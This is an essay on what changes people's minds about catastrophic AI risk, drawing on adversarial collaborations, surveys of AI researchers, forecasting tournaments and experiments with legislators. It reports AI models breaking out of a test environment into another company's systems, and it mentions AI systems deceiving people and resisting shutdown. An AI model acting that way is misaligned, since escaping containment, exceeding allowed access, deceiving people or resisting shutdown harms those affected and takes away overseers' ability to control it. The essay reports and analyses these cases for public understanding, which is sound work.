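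People who agree on a test in advance may still disagree about the result. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but often got a clearer idea of when it holds. Most people have much less invested in their opinion of AI than a scientist has in a theory, so they may change their minds more readily, though nobody has tested this.

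### A conversation about the off switch

In this invented example, Nadia puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%, and her colleague Tom at 2%. Over lunch Tom says, "I don't get the panic. We can always switch it off."

Nadia could reply that a clever AI would stop him, but she doesn't yet know what he means. He could be claiming that companies control the power supply, or predicting that someone would notice the danger and act in time. He could also be thinking only of today's chatbots. So she asks, "Do you mean there will always be a switch, or that somebody would use it soon enough?"

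Tom says he means both, but he has thought more about the switch. He points out that these systems run in data centers, which have power cables. Nadia agrees, so she turns to the forecast and asks what would make him doubt it. Tom thinks for a moment and says, "If one of them got out of wherever they keep it, and it wasn't supposed to."

Nadia tells Tom about the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, which ended with its models inside another company's systems. She also gives him the best argument against her example: "OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had turned some of the safeguards down. And the other company caught it." If she had left that out, Tom could have found it in a minute on his phone and would have had good reason to distrust whatever she said next.

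Tom hadn't heard about this and admits he would have bet against it. But he asks where the models could have gone. "The big ones can't hide on my laptop like a virus. They need racks of special chips, and somebody would see the bill."

Nadia had been imagining an escaped AI copying itself everywhere, and she realizes she had never asked what it would run on. She tells Tom this is a good point and lowers her estimate a little. She is still worried because chips get cheaper and an AI might not need to escape at all. If banks and hospitals depended on a system, she says, people might refuse to switch it off even after it started behaving strangely. Tom replies that companies shut down faulty products all the time. Neither has evidence at hand on how people would behave in that case.

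She then says she would worry much less if companies kept catching incidents like this early, including ones where the AI tried to hide what it was doing. Tom says he would worry more if a model ran outside its developer's control for more than a week. They agree to look at both questions again in a year.

Nobody has tested this conversation, and a real one would wander more. But it uses the parts of the research that seem most likely to carry over, since Nadia answers the reason Tom gives with specific evidence and doesn't pressure him. She also gives him a fair chance to persuade her.

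### How far should Tom move?

Tom can use probability theory to answer this if he can say how likely the evidence is under each view. Suppose he thinks an incident like OpenAI's had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The evidence is then three times as likely under the first view as under the second. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

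The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Tom's 2% is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. He multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

1/49 × 3 = 3/49.

To turn odds of 3 to 49 back into a probability, he divides 3 by 3 + 49, which gives 3/52, or about 5.8%.

Counting gives the same result. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that all look like ours to Tom, of which 20 end in an AI catastrophe and 980 don't. The incident happens in 12 of the 20 (60%) and in 196 of the 980 (20%). Of the 208 worlds with an incident, 12 end in catastrophe, or about 5.8%.

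The table shows where people with other starting points should end up.

| Starting estimate | Evidence 1.5 times likelier if the risk is real | 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2% | 3% | 5.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

Tom should also count the evidence on the other side. If he thinks the quick detection was two-thirds as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, his odds become 3/49 × 2/3 = 2/49, a probability of about 3.9%. Nadia can do the same with his point about chips. If she thinks the need for special hardware is 0.8 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, her odds fall from 1/4 to 1/5, and her estimate falls from 20% to about 17%.

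A change from 2% to 5.8% nearly triples Tom's estimate of the risk, but he would still say that catastrophe is very unlikely, and Nadia might go home thinking she had failed. To reach 50%, he would need evidence that is 49 times more likely if the risk is real than if it isn't. Four pieces of evidence, each three times more likely if the risk is real, would be more than enough if they were independent, but four articles about the same incident would count as only one piece.

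Tom also has reason to discount a story because of who chose it. Nadia follows AI news and is worried, so she would probably have an alarming incident to share even if the risk were small. If he thinks she would have a 90% chance of finding a story this striking in a dangerous world and a 60% chance in a safe one, the ratio is only 1.5, and he should raise his estimate to 3%. Nadia can make her evidence more informative by also telling him about the results that reassured her. The same discount applies to stories from a skeptic who picks only reassuring ones.

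Tom's starting estimate is the hardest number to defend. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, unlike the randomness of an ordinary die, so a single probability can mislead. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and a single number hides that range. Tom might more honestly say that his estimate is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. Evidence that is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't would then move him to somewhere between 0.3% and 25%. He should be more worried than before, but he still couldn't give Nadia a precise number.

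## What moves AI researchers who doubt the risk?

AI researchers disagree about the risk even more widely than Nadia and Tom do, and neither short readings nor months of paid debate have brought them much closer. Skeptical forecasters say that a demonstration of dangerous behavior would move them more than a theory. Some well-known commentators have revised their views in public as AI improved, but mostly about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and a person can expect it soon without expecting it to be dangerous.

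### What the skeptics believe

Field's survey found that experts tend to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program Field belonged to. People who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what AI researchers think.

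The table shows their average responses to some of Field's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
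| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

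If the same people answered the last two questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both. A researcher can think that people exaggerate the risk and still want colleagues to work on it, so someone who hopes to recruit that researcher may not need to change their mind about the probability first.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on and gaining resources. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of the idea or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well.

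People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, the study of ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that subject well, 15% thought people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

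The survey can't show that explaining the concepts is enough to persuade researchers who doubt the risk. People who worry about AI have a reason to read about it, so the worry may come first. The correlation is also weak. It accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and a few safety researchers could produce much of it.

In a hypothetical group of 110 experts, 10 work in AI safety. All 10 know about instrumental convergence, and none of them thinks the risk is overstated. Of the other 100, 20 know about it and 80 don't, and half of each group thinks the risk is overstated. Across all 110, 33% of those who know the idea think the risk is overstated (10 of 30), compared with 50% of those who don't (40 of 80). Despite this 17-point gap, teaching the idea to the 80 who don't know it might not change anyone's mind.

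Field ran a small experiment on this. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The others were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, and, as a baseline, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field couldn't distinguish the changes from chance.

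Only 87 people reached that point, about 22 per text. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between two groups of 22 has a standard error of about 0.36, so the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The readings also took less than five minutes. The result suggests that a short article won't transform an expert's views, but a course or a long conversation might do more.

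Some respondents said what had put them off. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, saying that anyone who could predict the future that way would be a very rich investor.

### Interviews and reading lists

In a long conversation, researchers can raise such objections and get an answer. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. The *AI Risk Discussions* website has transcripts of 83 of the interviews.

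Gates argued to the researchers that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. The researchers were split on both arguments. Some replied that developers would test systems and fix problems before release, or that nobody would design a training objective that rewarded avoiding shutdown. Others said that humans have alignment problems too and that society gets by without perfect alignment.

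About five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The apparent large advantage over Field's readings is uncertain, because there was no control group and respondents were describing their own change of mind to the people who had tried to interest them in the subject. A "lasting effect" could also include becoming surer that the arguments were wrong.

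In the interviews, 24 of the 58 people whom Gates asked directly (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation. That share may overstate how many of all the interviewees did, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind. If none of the other 39 had, the share would be 25%.

Still, the interviews may really have worked better than the readings. Gates could respond to what each person said, and only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, so many were hearing the arguments for the first time. More researchers have probably heard them by now. Some of the researchers who weren't interested in working on alignment said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Such examples are easier to find today than they were in 2022.

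*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a small follow-up in which 28 conference authors read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. Their favorite was a series by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt about how AI systems can change in kind as they grow. Their least favorite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, although it is popular among people who already worry about AI. Common complaints were that the material was too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears, and lacked empirical evidence.

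In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They weren't asked whether it had changed their estimate of the risk. A commenter on the paper noted that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. A researcher could therefore agree with every word and still doubt the risk. Someone choosing an article for a skeptical colleague should probably pick a technical one that also makes the claim the two of them disagree about.

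### Four months of paid argument

Karger and colleagues describe the longest attempt to settle the disagreement by argument, a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters failed to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could win money for explanations that helped others forecast better.

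The institute couldn't check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accurate ones, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. That gave them a reason to understand the other side, but it didn't directly reward anyone for being right about AI. A forecaster who was good at guessing colleagues' opinions might have no special insight into the future.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts.

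| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The last row comes from a post-tournament survey, which fewer people answered. Even when both groups had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate was six times as high, which suggests that the two sides disagreed about more than when AGI would arrive.

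In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants discussed why so few people had changed their minds. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week and the participant had forgotten the question by then. Another said they had never had a conversation in a slow comment thread that changed both people's views, and kept wanting to set up a call. A third thought that belonging to rival groups had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

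The experts also weren't typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the world's most important problems. They may have been harder to persuade than the average AI researcher, because many had already thought about the subject and reached a conclusion.

These estimates may be less reliable than they look. When the institute asked members of the public to state the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, rather than as a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. An institute employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament hadn't tested this. If a researcher says 1%, it may be worth asking whether "one in a hundred" sounds right too.

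When asked how they would divide another $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the gap in their forecasts.

### What would change a forecaster's mind

The institute's next project addressed some of the complaints about the tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of work in spring 2023 by 11 people who worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. This time the two groups worked together, concentrated on AI and could talk on video calls. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

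The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart.

The groups also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would take such a finding seriously because it would confirm in practice what they had heard in theory. If nobody found this by 2030, the worried group would be somewhat reassured.

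But even this question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives a worrying event a 20% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the skeptic's estimate falls to 0.41%. If it does, the estimate more than triples to 3.37%, which is still over 20 points below the other side's original 25%.

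The skeptics and the worried group shared few of their strongest cruxes. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AIs seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. AI's near-term effect on the economy, which people often argue about, was not a strong crux for either group.

The deeper disagreement was over what to expect by default. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics considered a poor way to predict the future.

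The worried and skeptical participants both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical skeptic by 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would have some terrible effect within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being. Several skeptics said that a 1% risk was alarmingly high. People who start by comparing their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century could easily miss how much they agree on.

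### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 forecasts with what happened on 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

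The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to distrust their predictions of slow AI progress, but they are much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would kill anyone. On all the questions together, which also covered subjects such as green energy and nuclear weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with how much danger a person expected by 2100.

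More recent forecasts have done better, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was close on four of the five benchmarks it discusses and 20 points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills. One reason for the miss seems to be that people considered how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend. Field's respondent was right that trends can stop, but people who ignored the trend on Cybench did worse.

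### Do events move people more than arguments?

In the spring 2023 project, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three changed their estimates because of an event outside the project, not because of its eight weeks of argument. Many other people saw GPT-4 as a reason to worry more.

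The best evidence on how events affect larger groups comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters answered in summer 2025 and spring 2026 when asked how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

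The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved over nine months of news. That is more convergence than in the tournament, although the question was different and people also kept hearing arguments during those months. Of the 264 people, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

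People can also expect AI to matter more without fearing it. In the same survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

AI repeatedly beat expectations between 2022 and 2026, but the typical expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe shows no clear rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was rapid, and 2% if it was slow. The tournament's AI experts had given 12% in 2022, without any condition about the pace of progress. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people and many of the earlier experts had ties to effective altruism.

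Individual changes of mind are easier to date. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

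Ege Erdil, an AI researcher known for expecting a longer wait, has moved less far. Erdil was a guest on an earlier podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an explosive leap past human experts before 2029. The 30-year figure and the 2040 date may not refer to quite the same milestone, but the wait Erdil expects seems to have shortened.

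Neither was announcing a new estimate of the danger. Public changes of mind are also a biased sample, because people who gradually stop worrying, or never start, have less reason to publish an essay about it. The worried forecasters who became less worried in 2023 appear only in a report's anonymous data.

Such announcements may still influence colleagues. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Giving weight to peers' views can be sensible, since a colleague whose judgment you trust may have learned something you haven't. But if ten researchers all changed their minds because one respected colleague did, they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

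On this evidence, events seem to change technical people's minds more than arguments do, at least about timing. Nobody has tested this properly, because researchers can't randomly assign who experiences a breakthrough. Events and arguments also work together, since an AI that proves a theorem or breaks out of a test is evidence of danger only to someone who knows an argument connecting it with danger. That may be why the skeptics wanted demonstrations of the specific behavior the theory predicted.

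### Which objections has progress weakened?

The objection that has held up worst is that current AI can't produce anything new. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models "lack depth and the reasoning abilities required to synthesise new knowledge." In 2025, the median expert on the longitudinal panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

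The claim that AGI is too far away to worry about has also become weaker. METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

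A skeptic can still reply that work in software and mathematics is easier to check than work in most jobs. Many experts do expect a longer wait. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert thought it 80% likely that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they did agree, the median expert thought it would probably happen around 2050. These are forecasts of what the panel will say, which isn't quite the same as forecasting AGI. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report after blurring a similar distinction.

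Progress in AI has only partly answered the objection that AIs are tools with no goals of their own. The models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment took steps nobody had asked for, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts, but they were still pursuing their assigned task. The incident also doesn't meet the forecasters' crux, which requires an AI to copy itself or avoid shutdown, not just break out and steal data.

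The same incident supports both sides of the argument about testing. Some researchers Gates interviewed expected developers to catch problems before release. In a sense OpenAI did, because its models were still in testing, but the test itself caused the break-in at another company.

Other objections are about as strong as they were in 2022. In the tournament, skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, partly because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. AI's progress in mathematics doesn't affect that argument. Skeptics also expected people to defend themselves and governments to regulate. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. A skeptic could cite this as a sign that governments react, but a worried researcher could answer that the models had already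 been released.

Progress in AI also hasn't settled whether AI's owners are a bigger danger than AI itself. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways," and more capable AI strengthens that worry. A researcher who holds this view may agree that AI is dangerous and still see no reason to work on alignment, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants would make the problem worse.

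## What moves policymakers?

Emails and briefings can interest policymakers in a topic, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they change what policymakers support. In 2026 several American politicians called for stricter AI rules after alarming public events, though this had led to little federal law by the end of November. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the case for existential risk on lawmakers, so most of the evidence comes from other topics.

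### Stories and facts by email

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which concerned AI policy in general. Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. They randomly assigned legislators to one of six messages, each with an invitation to a webinar on AI.

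Some messages told a story, such as one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, or one about growing competition between the US and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control message only described the think tank and linked to its website. Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

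Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information did about as well. Legislators of both parties were as interested in AI's social and ethical effects as in its economic ones.

The 30% is a relative increase. If 5 out of every 100 legislators in the control group had engaged, a story would have added one or two more. A click also shows interest, not a change of belief. A legislator who thinks the worries about AI are silly might click out of curiosity, and some of the clicks probably came from aides.

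Legislators in states with more legislative staff and longer sessions engaged much more, so lawmakers with the least help were the hardest to reach. Legislators in states that hadn't passed AI laws also engaged more. An email about AI was still fairly novel in 2021 and may be easier to ignore now.

### Do officials act on evidence?

Officials sometimes act on research. Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors would pay to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs when they did. Telling mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But almost no proposal for reducing existential risk from AI is as easy to adopt as a reminder letter, which is cheap, draws few objections, and doesn't need anyone else's approval.

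Policymakers may also respond more to good news than to bad. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers changed their beliefs more when a development program turned out better than expected than when it turned out worse, and that they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If they treat evidence about AI the same way, good news about its benefits will influence them more than an equally well-supported warning.

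Many officials never look at the information they are given. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators a website showing what their constituents thought about various policies. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterward.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists can change lawmakers' public positions by giving them information. Its four experiments took place in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, with real lobbyists and real legislation. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans met legislators in their offices to discuss bills, and a nonpartisan aide for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education programs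 and asked them to tweet their support.

The table shows how often legislators publicly supported a bill or program, by cosponsoring it in the first experiment and by tweeting in the others. The effects are in percentage points and account for differences between the bills.

| Who gave the information | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
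| Veterans' advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5 to 3 |
| Legislative aide, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 | −2 to 10 |
| College lobbyist, email, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4 to 1 |
| College lobbyist, email and post, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4 to 2 |
| Head of a college association, email, 2018 | 0% | 0% | 0 | No one tweeted |

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists but respond to the same information from an aide. The evidence is stronger for the claim about lobbyists than for the claim about the aide. The aide's raw effect was 10 points, but by chance the aide had discussed more of the bills that were already popular. Accounting for that reduces the effect to 4 points, which could also be due to chance. But in an experiment the year before, the same aide raised cosponsorship by about 5 points, so the aide's influence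 may well be real.

The results for lobbyists don't rule out small effects either. In the 2016 email experiment, a 30% increase like the one Schiff and Schiff found would have raised support from 2.9% to 3.8%, which is well within the plausible range. The control groups in the 2016 and 2017 experiments also got an email asking them to tweet, so these experiments tested only whether adding a page of research helped.

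It would make sense for legislators to trust the aide more. A lobbyist for a college will praise a program that funds colleges whether or not the program is good, so legislators should discount the praise. An aide with no stake in a bill has less reason to praise a bad one. People whose job is to warn about AI or to sell it have the same problem as the college lobbyist.

Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments in which information alone did little. In one, a phone call from an interest group didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying a legislator's staff increased public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner. A dinner gives the lobbyist more time, but it may also leave the staffer feeling friendlier or indebted, so the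 result doesn't show that the increase came from a longer explanation.

All four lobbying experiments took place after other people had written most of the legislation. Information may matter more while staff are still deciding what a bill should contain.

### How this differs from talking to a friend

Politicians have to deal with dozens of subjects besides AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff and can't spend much time deciphering technical papers. Campaign donations can help people get meetings with politicians. In a randomized experiment, an organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the organization revealed that those members were campaign donors.

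Campaigners often meet with an aide, who then has to explain the argument to the politician. Even an aide who was convinced may find it hard to repeat a six-step argument accurately. Politicians also learn from each other. The Niskanen Center describes research on legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with these legislators began voting with them more often on the committee's subject, presumably because they now trusted their knowledge of it. A campaigner with time for only a few meetings might therefore do best to see the people whom others consult.

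A politician who signs a statement also leaves a record that opponents can quote, whereas a friend can change their mind and change it back a week later without anyone noticing. The prospect of being quoted makes politicians slower to take a position, and it may make them slower to abandon one.

The widest gap is between being convinced of the risk and being able to act on it. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 at which Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction." Democrat Maxwell Frost also worried about disaster, but said, "I don't have faith in this institution." Frost already seems to think the risk is real, so convincing him of it wouldn't help much. To act, he would need support from colleagues, committee time and a bill that could pass.

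### What ControlAI says it learned

The most detailed account of briefing lawmakers on AI risk comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. García Martínez leads its work with the UK Parliament. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the first briefings, and the other 14 were with staff only.

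ControlAI asked UK parliamentarians to sign a public statement. It points out that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction."

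García Martínez says the first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters thought they were taking a bigger risk. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. Party mattered less than she had expected, and more depended on a parliamentarian's background, such as whether they had studied computer science or had a child who worked in technology. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down without any engineer having programmed them to.

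After one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez started bringing up possible next steps earlier in the conversation. She advises people to give every party the same message and to say when a question is outside their expertise. Her colleague advised accepting a politician's offer of coffee, even if the queue is long, because someone who rushes through talking points seems to want only a signature.

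According to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the statement had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026. About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for a team of about three. Its writers acknowledge a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded.

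The comparison is also less favorable to ControlAI than it looks. It sets the group's first 16 months against the entire histories of older groups, including one that is 40 years old and another that is 15. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law, collected 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years, or about 118 a year compared with ControlAI's 94. The Big Ask had several times as many people lobbying Parliament as ControlAI, and its motion was easier to sign, but it ended with the Climate Change Act.

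ControlAI's numbers don't clearly support the claim that the message is "spreading faster and faster" either. The campaign passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about a year after it started, or roughly eight a month. It added about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) was still reporting "more than 125." Perhaps signatures slowed because the people easiest to persuade had already signed. García Martínez could still be right that the subject is spreading in other ways. Parliament held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and some of the politicians who have spoken about it had no contact with ControlAI.

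These figures can't show how many minds the briefings changed. Parliamentarians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. The news about AI also became more alarming during those months. According to the assessment, some signatories might have reached similar views anyway, but ControlAI was still the major contributor. Its evidence is that parliamentarians in other countries hadn't spoken out in the same way.

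ControlAI could get better evidence by choosing at random whom to invite first. Suppose it invited 200 of 400 parliamentarians, 60 accepted and 30 of those signed. The conversion rate would be 50%, but if 10 of the 200 people it hadn't invited also signed, the invitations would have added only about 20 signatures. That estimate would be too low if signatories recruited colleagues from the uninvited group, but it would still be far better evidence than the conversion rate.

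An MP could also sign the statement without believing that AI might kill everyone. Its first sentence reports what other people have said, so it is true whether or not they are right. The MP's main reason could be that the government had promised to regulate AI and hadn't done so.

Supporters have also proposed legislation. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also wrote a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. Only about 47 of the signatories in May were MPs, or 7% of the 650 in the House of Commons. Elections can also remove supporters from Parliament. The Conservative Environment Network had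 more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

### Groups that argue against new rules

Lawmakers also hear from people who think new rules would do more harm than good. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, who founded the technology think tank ITIF, told them, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also asked the government to seriously fund AI safety research, because people need to know more about how the models work.

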